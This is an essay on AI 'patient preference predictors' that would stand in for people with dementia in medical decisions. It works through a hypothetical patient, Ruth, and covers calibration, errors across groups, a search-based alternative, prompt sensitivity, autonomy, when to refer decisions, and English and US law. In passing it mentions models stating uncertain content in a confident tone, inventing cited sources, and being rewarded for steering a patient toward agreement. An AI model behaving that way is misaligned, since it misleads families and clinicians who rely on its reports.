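Suppose two models are both right 75% of the time. One always reports 75% confidence. The other reports 95% confidence on half its predictions and 55% on the rest, and is right at those rates. Both are calibrated, but the second is far more useful. If it predicted with 95% confidence that Ruth would refuse resuscitation, her daughter would have a strong reason to look for supporting passages in the record. If its confidence were 55%, she would know the prediction was little better than a guess.

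In the kidney experiment, GPT-4's average stated confidence with one example was 75.6 out of 100, and its accuracy was 75.5%. With three and five examples, its average confidence was about 79, and its accuracy was 78.2% and 80.0%. The close match is encouraging, but a model that gave a confidence of 78 for every patient would match almost as well without distinguishing easy cases from hard ones. A proper check would group the predictions by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. It would also use real patients, because a model may be well calibrated on artificial people who follow a formula and overconfident about someone who does not.

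The wording of a prediction can mislead even when the number is sound. Earp and colleagues warned in 2024 that language models can write in a highly confident tone even when the content is uncertain, so surrogates might give a P4 too much weight. They suggested that it should compute and state its uncertainty. This would also describe patients who were themselves unsure more accurately. If Ruth wavered about resuscitation all her life, the P4 should report 55% rather than produce a fluent paragraph in her voice explaining why she would refuse.

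### Errors across groups

A model can be equally accurate for two groups of people while making much worse mistakes about one group. For example, each group might have 100 patients, half of whom want resuscitation.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Want resuscitation, but the model predicts refusal | 15 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Refuse resuscitation, but the model predicts acceptance | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
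| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |

In group B, the model would wrongly predict refusal for half of the people who want to live. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) discusses a standard called equalised odds, which requires each kind of error to be equally common in every group. The model fails this standard even though it is equally accurate across groups.

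Ahmad argues that even equal error rates would not be enough, because the two errors differ in seriousness. If doctors withhold resuscitation from someone who wanted it, that person dies. If they resuscitate someone who would have refused, the family and doctors can still review what to do next. Developers can build this into the model by giving the errors different costs. Suppose a wrongly predicted refusal counts as four times as bad as a wrongly predicted acceptance, and *p* is the probability that the patient would refuse. Predicting refusal has an expected cost of 4 × (1 − *p*), and predicting acceptance has an expected cost of *p*. Refusal is the better prediction only if:

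*4 × (1 − p) < p, so p > 0.8*

The model would then predict refusal only when its estimated probability of refusal was above 80%. Its overall accuracy would usually fall, because it would predict acceptance for many people who would probably refuse. The rule also depends on calibration, since a model that gives a probability of 85% when it should give 60% would wrongly predict refusal. Somebody also has to make the moral judgment that one error is four times as bad as the other. A person who dreaded surviving with severe brain damage might consider the two errors much closer in seriousness, and could say so in the record.

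A model's errors can differ between groups because of its training data. Ahmad cites studies in which Black and Hispanic patients in the United States were less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation. He attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to cultural differences. A model trained on such orders would learn to predict refusal of resuscitation less often for Black patients. Forcing it to predict refusal equally often for all groups would remove the disparity in its predictions but misrepresent patients whose wishes really do differ. Developers would have to find out what people in each group want instead of relying on hospital records.

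Individual data should help people whose views are unusual for their group, and Ahmad expects models of a single patient to do much better than models of a population. Earp and colleagues make the same claim for the P4. However, critics they answer in their 2026 article warn that a fine-tuned model may default to the views most common in its original training data. This would be most likely when the person wrote little, or wrote in a language or from a tradition that the training data barely covered. Ahmad's paper is conceptual and reports no error rates, so it doesn't show how much accuracy would vary between people in a working system. Averages such as 70.6% or 81.7% don't show this variation either, and a test with 12 patients is far too small to measure it.

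### Hypothetical choices by competent people

Almost all of these tests compare a prediction with a competent person's answer about an imagined situation, or with an answer that a formula or a panel of experts produced for them. This is a reasonable way to compare models with relatives. But a perfect score would mean that the model could reproduce Ruth's guess at 71 about what she would want at 80. Healthy people often mispredict what life with illness would be like, and a model that learns their answers will learn those mistakes.

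*Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review written with preference predictors in mind, examined models that predict how patients will describe their own health after treatment. Researchers can check these predictions by asking the patients later. The models' performance was poor to moderate, and the most useful information was often what the patient had reported before treatment. Predicting how someone will feel is a different task from predicting what they will choose, but both matter to Ruth's daughter, and the models seem weaker where their predictions can be checked against what happens.

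Everyday preferences would allow a more realistic test, because a person with dementia can often still show what she wants. Researchers could give a model the record Ruth made at 71 and ask it to predict what she will do at 80: whether she stays in bed until nine, joins the lunch table or eats alone, and lets a carer help her dress. They could compare its predictions with what she does over the following month and with her daughter's predictions. The results would show how well a record made nine years earlier predicts Ruth's current choices. They would not establish what she would have decided about a care home while she still had capacity, but if the model could not predict her everyday choices, there would be little reason to rely on its advice about where she should live.

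## Quoting the record, predicting from it, or referring the decision

Even an accurate prediction does not settle what an AI proxy should do with it. If Ruth's daughter asks whether Ruth should go to hospital, the proxy can quote what Ruth wrote, estimate what she would choose, or explain that her record does not answer the question and leave the decision to a person. Bioethicists have argued about whether to quote or predict since Earp and colleagues proposed the P4 in 2024.

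### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani says a P4 has two aims, to match what the patient would have chosen and to base its answer on the patient's own expressed views instead of statistics about similar people. She argues that the model is unnecessary if the patient's data contain the relevant view and unhelpful if they don't. Without that view, a P4 has to draw on what other people think, as a P3 does, but everyone would know that a P3 was doing this.

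Her example is Alice, who has brain damage after a car crash and left no directive. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. In one version of the case, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse, but its answer would not show that she had said this recently, to someone she trusted, in a long and serious conversation.

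In another version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often wrote that she agreed. Lately she has confided doubts to a friend, but she still repeats the old view to her family because she fears their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to reproduce the view that appears more often. Earp and colleagues suggested training longer on the more important sources, but this would not help here because both sets of messages are private conversations with people close to Alice.

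Developers could keep some of the context by including the date and recipient in every training example, but the family still couldn't tell from an answer whether the model had used them. Marchegiani points out that no current method can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message.

### The Patient Preference Retriever

Marchegiani's alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, a search system that returns what the patient wrote. It would work as follows:

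1. The developer gathers the patient's messages, emails and other records and cleans up the text.
2. A language model divides the text into passages without cutting anyone off mid-thought, and the system attaches a date and source to each one.
3. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores these in a database.
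4. A clinician enters the decision, and a language model rewrites it as two opposing statements, such as "I want to go to hospital" and "I do not want to go to hospital".
5. The system converts both statements into vectors and finds the stored passages closest to each.
6. A language model sets out those passages word for word, for and against, with the date, context and a link to the original.

The patient's family and clinicians then decide how much weight to give each passage. Because the search compares meanings, it could find Ruth's "I'd go in for something they can fix", which contains neither "hospital" nor "pneumonia". Searching separately for each side also helps with a case like Alice's, since her many statements from the church years could not keep her recent doubts out of the results.

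Sorting is the weakest step. Embedding models often give a sentence and its negation similar vectors, so a passage could end up on the wrong side. A language model that read each passage would probably sort them better, and Marchegiani allows for such a design. But sorting also involves interpretation. Her sample results list Alice's registration as an organ donor among the evidence that she might not want life support, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is among the evidence that she might. Neither shows what Alice would choose. A donor, for example, may still want every treatment that could save her. The retriever therefore makes inferences too, although the family can see and reject them.

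A search can also miss a passage, so the results should carry a warning that they may be incomplete. Quoting people's messages word for word threatens privacy more than predicting from them does. A search about life support might show Alice's family a message about an affair, or a friend's account of his own illness. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial reader with a duty of confidentiality could check the results first. She presents the design as feasible but has not tested it.

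### Inferring from a pattern of choices

The dilemma leaves out evidence spread across many choices. Suppose Ruth's doctor offers her a sedative to stop her going out at night, though it would leave her drowsy during the day. She never wrote about sedatives, but over the years she stopped taking sleeping pills, turned down a strong painkiller after her hip fracture, asked for a local anaesthetic, changed a blood pressure tablet that made her foggy, and put up with hay fever because the medicine dulled her.

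Each of these choices is weak evidence. Suppose each is 1.5 times as likely from someone who would refuse the sedative as from someone who would accept it. If the probability of refusal starts at 50%, one such choice raises it to 60%. If the five are independent, they multiply the odds by:

*1.5⁵ = 7.6, which makes the probability 7.6 ÷ 8.6 = 88%*

No single passage contains that conclusion. If all five choices came from a general dislike of medicines, they would not be independent, and the true probability would be lower.

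Marchegiani could reply that the retriever would find all five passages and let Ruth's daughter draw the conclusion. That is a good reply for five choices, but it is less convincing for the 28 trade-offs that GPT-4 used in the cancer experiment. Few people could work out just by reading them how much survival a patient would give up to save a given amount of money.

Predictions of this kind also blur the line between a P4 and a P3. The five choices are Ruth's own, but the figure of 1.5 has to come from what other people do, so both defenders and critics of the P4 have to accept that the estimate draws on both. In a note, Marchegiani accepts that how accurate the P4 is when direct evidence is missing is an empirical question. She would want it to beat both the retriever and human surrogates, probably by a wide margin, to make up for being harder to check.

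She also argues that the simulations of a thousand Americans tell us little about a P4, because those researchers put interview transcripts into the prompt, and years of someone's digital records would probably exceed the limits of current models. This is only partly right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted a million tokens in 2024, as several leading models do now. That is about 750,000 English words, or roughly 40 two-hour interviews. Everything Ruth recorded on purpose would easily fit, but her private messages might not, since someone who writes 500 words a day would reach the limit in about four years.

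Even then, the retriever could select the relevant passages and a language model could base its estimate on those alone, without fine-tuning or a prompt that includes everything. This may work better than a very long prompt, because models can overlook details in the middle of one. Ruth's daughter would see the estimate next to the passages it is based on.

### Text prediction and unstable answers

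Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, questions whether a language model is the right tool for predicting a patient's preferences. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text. Climate models also make predictions, he points out, but nobody expects one to predict medical preferences if given enough data.

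The comparison is a little unfair, because people write about what they want, and atmospheric data contain no such statements. Language models given personal data have also predicted people's survey answers better than chance. Sharadin's argument is a good reason to test separately whether models can predict medical choices, but it does not show that they can't.

His objection about prompts is harder to answer. He notes that wording affects a model's answers, that a wording that works on one model may fail on another, and that fine-tuning can change which wordings work. This is a particular problem for the P4 because each patient would have a separately fine-tuned model, so a prompt that worked well for the last hundred patients might not work for Ruth. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, add that nobody would rely on a human surrogate who supported or opposed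 life support depending on how the doctor phrased the question. They still wanted researchers to test the idea, and later helped to develop the Swiss prototype.

Earp and colleagues reply that wording affects people's answers too, and that developers can combine the results of several prompts or limit users to pretested prompts. Combining results would make the answers steadier, but it could also hide an even split in the results, which Ruth's daughter would need to know about.

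Starke and Jox also argue that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding the reasons behind their preferences. Earp and colleagues doubt this, since it would help to know that a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knew why. They add that a P4 could give reasons for people to examine. In their example, it cites a June 1990 email in which John told Jack that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as Jack's father was after a stroke.

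A reason like that would be very useful if the email existed. But language models sometimes invent sources, so someone would have to look for the email and read what John wrote. A P4 that gives reasons therefore needs a retriever to search for the sources it cites.

### Whether a prediction respects autonomy

A correct prediction may still fail to respect the person's autonomy. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that respecting autonomy involves more than delivering the "right" treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, discuss his example of a doctor who secretly gives a competent patient a placebo, reasonably believing that the patient would prefer it. Annoni thinks the example shows that satisfying a presumed preference is not enough to respect a patient's autonomy, whether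 or not the patient has capacity.

Earp and colleagues answer that the two cases differ because the doctor could have asked the competent patient, whose present choice comes first. Nobody can ask an incapacitated patient, so others have to follow the usual order, with directives before general values. They describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum and note that medicine already does not always require explicit consent, for example when doctors treat unconscious patients in an emergency.

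This deals with the placebo, but it does not make a prediction the same as a choice. In a later reply, which Marchegiani quotes, Annoni insists that the preference must come from "some specific act of self-determination". A stray remark in an email might fail that test even if the retriever quoted it exactly. Marchegiani thinks some private messages would pass, such as a long exchange in which someone decides to become an organ donor.

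Both sides rank a directive above a prediction. Funer and Hempeler do too, and they want more investment in digital tools that help people plan ahead. The disagreement matters most when no directive exists and the prediction conflicts with the person's comfort or safety. If the prediction carries some of Ruth's former authority, it could justify accepting some harm to her. Annoni's view would require another justification for following the prediction, such as honouring her identity or easing the burden on her daughter.

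### Approving predictions in advance

People could avoid much of this dispute by checking the predictions while they still have capacity. *Beyond presumed autonomy* (Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, 2025) proposes a "P4-Assisted Living Will", in which people formally consent to the use of a P4 and confirm that the resulting document fits their values. Earp and colleagues welcome this and a similar suggestion that a P4 could fill in a directive for the person to approve or edit.

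Suppose that when Ruth is 71, a model predicts that she would refuse a feeding tube in advanced dementia. She thinks it over, adds "but offer me food for as long as I'll take it", and signs. The prediction is now her directive, so her daughter no longer has to trust the model. It matters little who drafted the sentence, just as a will is still Ruth's if a solicitor wrote it.

This works only if Ruth thinks the answer through instead of adopting the model's view, as some participants in the Singapore study may have done. If she answers the most important questions before she sees any predictions, comparing her answers with the predictions will also show how well the model predicts her. If it matched 34 of 40 answers, its accuracy would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 93%, and the six mistakes might reveal a subject on which it predicts her answers poorly.

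Her approval should cover only the answers she has seen. Letting the model predict her answers to new questions is closer to appointing a surrogate, so she should give or refuse permission for that separately. Developers should also avoid using her approval to reward the model, since that could reward it for steering her, as in the mealtimes example. Sharadin raises the same worry about rewarding accurate predictions.

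### A threshold for withholding treatment

Suppose nobody can find a relevant instruction and someone has to act on a probability. Counting a wrongly predicted refusal as four times as bad as a wrongly predicted acceptance gave a threshold of 80%, and the same reasoning works for any pair of costs. Let *p* be the probability that the person would refuse the treatment, *Cw* the cost of wrongly withholding it, and *Ct* the cost of wrongly giving it. Withholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *Cw* and treating has one of *p* × *Ct*, so withholding is better only if:

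*(1 − p) × Cw < p × Ct, so p > Cw ÷ (Cw + Ct)*

The threshold is 0.9 if wrongly withholding is nine times as bad as wrongly treating, and 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad.

If Ruth's record has no answer about resuscitation, and wrongly withholding it would be nine times as bad as wrongly giving it, an 85% probability that she would refuse would not justify withholding it.

The costs should reflect how much difference the treatment would make. Suppose the doctor thinks that hospital would raise Ruth's chance of surviving pneumonia from 70% to 85%. Score a death she would have wanted to avoid at 100 and a frightening week she would have refused at 5. Wrongly keeping her at home then costs 15 on average, because hospital would save her life 15% of the time. The threshold for keeping her at home is:

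*15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.75*

If going to hospital improved Ruth's chance of survival by only two percentage points, the threshold would fall to about 0.29. A 60% probability that she would refuse hospital would support sending her in the first case but keeping her at home in this one. A better prognosis from the doctor may therefore be more useful to her daughter than a better prediction from the proxy.

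Ruth is the best person to choose these scores while she can. If she would refuse hospital because she does not want more years with dementia, wrongly sending her there would be far worse for her than a frightening week. The rule is only for cases where her wishes are uncertain, and the proxy should not use it to reconsider a clear refusal that fits the situation.

### When to refer the decision

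Referring the decision to a person can also do harm, such as by causing delay or distress. Suppose the two possible errors are still weighted nine to one, a human would always decide correctly, and asking does 0.2 units of harm on the same scale. Referral then has the lowest expected harm whenever *p* is between 20% and about 98%. Humans also make mistakes, and if those raised the expected harm of referral to 0.5, the range would narrow to between 50% and about 94%. In either case the proxy should refer any prediction close to the 90% threshold, where deciding by itself has the highest expected harm.

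An AI proxy should also refer the decision, whatever its estimate, if:

- Ruth resists what her record asks for, or seems content in a condition she said she would refuse to live in
- relevant passages conflict, and their dates and reasons don't explain why
- its prediction changes when someone rewords the question
- the decision can wait and would be hard to reverse
- Ruth gave it no leeway on the subject
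- a relative or doctor reports something important that the record doesn't contain

Referring a decision to someone does not guarantee that they will decide independently. Starke and Jox think that once a P4 had proved more accurate than surrogates, no surrogate could realistically go against it. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, expect legal pressure too. Courts have preferred substituted judgment to best interests when they could apply it, so doctors might feel bound by a prediction even if the family thinks the treatment is hurting the patient.

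In the small test of P4-DT, surrogates who had the model's help often did not adopt its answers, which is some evidence that people don't defer to it automatically. But their choices were hypothetical, and a frightened family in intensive care may behave differently. Earp and colleagues want P4 use to be optional and hospital policies to keep humans responsible. They would begin with small studies that measure how much pressure people feel to agree. Showing Ruth's daughter the passages before the estimate would also help, since she could form her own view first.

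How the proxy helps should depend on the time available. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that preference predictors have not reached hospitals because they are modelled on advance directives. The predictors produce a few general preferences, regardless of the setting, the time available or the people involved.

Ruth's daughter has a few hours to decide about the pneumonia. The proxy should show her what Ruth wrote at 77 about going into hospital "for something they can fix", her older fear of being ill among strangers, and her remark that she had been a fool to wait with her broken hip. It should also suggest asking the doctor how likely Ruth is to recover at home and in hospital. If nobody can reach her daughter during the night, the doctor can read the same passages. If they don't amount to a refusal and hospital offers a real benefit,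 the doctor has good reason to send Ruth in, because her daughter can still bring her home the next day.

The proxy should always refer the care home decision to Ruth's daughter. She has weeks to decide, selling the house would be hard to undo, and no study has tested whether a model can predict such a choice. The proxy could still list what Ruth wrote about mealtimes, help and her daughter's exhaustion, so that her daughter can compare each option with the list.

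### What an entry should contain

Most of the problems with searching old messages arise because people wrote them for another purpose. Someone making a record on purpose can supply the missing context. An entry about hospital might look like this:

| Field | Ruth's entry | What a proxy could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "If I have dementia and get ill, look after me at home." | It could rely on a summary that changes her meaning |
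| Reason | "I'd be frightened on a ward and wouldn't know when I was leaving." | It could take a fear of wards for a wish to die |
| Date | Written at 71, repeated at 74 | It could put this ahead of a newer entry |
| Scope | Illness in moderate or advanced dementia; not broken bones | It could leave a fracture untreated |
| Strength | "A strong wish. If I turned out to be calm there, I'd be glad to be wrong." | It could treat a forecast as a final decision |
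| Leeway | Her daughter may overrule it if the doctor expects her home within a fortnight; an AI system may not | It could overrule her itself, or tell her daughter that nobody can |
| Exceptions | "Take me in if you can't control the pain at home." | It could leave her in pain to follow the general rule |

An exception, unlike leeway, is part of Ruth's own instruction and applies without anyone's permission. The reason helps when neither leeway nor an exception quite fits, for example if her daughter could stay beside her on the ward.

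Labelled fields would also make the retriever more reliable. It could leave out entries that do not apply to Ruth's stage of dementia and put the newest first, without inferring the stage or date from the wording. Ruth could also mark who may read each entry, so that a care home would see her mealtimes but not her finances.

### Text and trained weights over the years

A record may go unused for a decade after it is made. Earp and colleagues note that people's memories change, whereas a model's internal representations stay the same once its developers fix them. The model holds those representations in its weights, the numbers set by training. If someone ran the same weights with the same software and settings, Ruth's model could give much the same answers when she is 80 as it gave when she was 71.

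Keeping the model running for that long is difficult. Ruth made her record nine years ago, before OpenAI had released the first GPT model. Companies also withdraw their models. When OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, customers' fine-tuned versions stopped working and they had to train replacements. Someone who keeps an open model on their own computer avoids this, but still needs compatible software and a person who can run it. They would also be relying on an old model when much better ones exist.

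Plain text is much easier to keep. A record of 20,000 words fills about 40 printed pages, and Ruth's daughter can read it without any software. Each new model can read it too, so predictions may improve without Ruth doing anything. People can still lose text, for example if the only copy is in an account whose password nobody knows, so Ruth should give copies to her daughter and her doctor.

Predictions can change even when the text of the record does not. If one model predicts that Ruth would refuse a treatment and its replacement predicts that she would accept, the change of model may be the only reason. Given Sharadin's point about prompts, a prompt tested on the old model may not suit the new one, which makes such differences more likely.

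Ruth could leave a way to test new models. The developer would keep her 40 blind answers out of the training data and prompts, and every new model would have to predict them. If the old model matched 34 and the new one only 25, her family should stop using the new one for predictions, though it could still search and quote her record. Predictions Ruth had approved would be unaffected, because the record would contain them as her signed words.

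A trained model might also be worth keeping, especially if Ruth had authorised that version, although anyone with the text can train another. The model can't replace the original text, because nobody can reliably recover the text, with its dates and reasons, from the weights.

### Whether the law allows an AI proxy

In England and Wales, an AI system cannot hold the proxy's role. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires an attorney for health and welfare to be an individual aged 18 or over. A trust corporation can also be an attorney for property and money. Similar limits apply to deputies appointed by the Court of Protection.

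In the United States, state law governs the appointment of a health care agent, and the wording varies between states. California's Probate Code defines the agent as an "individual", and New York's Public Health Law defines one as an "adult". Software is neither, so an AI system cannot be the legal decision-maker under these definitions, but they do not stop a human agent from consulting one.

A record can have legal force even though the AI system reading it has none. Under the English Act, a valid advance decision to refuse treatment binds doctors if it applies to the situation. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the person must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness, and state that it applies even if their life is at risk. A prediction could meet these conditions if Ruth had approved it, but not if she had never seen it.

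Other parts of the record carry less weight. Whoever decides in Ruth's best interests must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and especially anything relevant that she wrote while she had capacity. That would include her wish to stay at home, but the decision-maker could still conclude that she should move.

The Act also provides for people who have no relative or friend to consult. Before giving such a person serious medical treatment, the NHS must normally appoint an independent mental capacity advocate, a human who represents and supports them, unless the treatment is urgent. Similar rules cover long stays in hospital and moves into a care home. An AI proxy for such a person could give the advocate quotations from the record, along with any prediction and how uncertain that prediction is.
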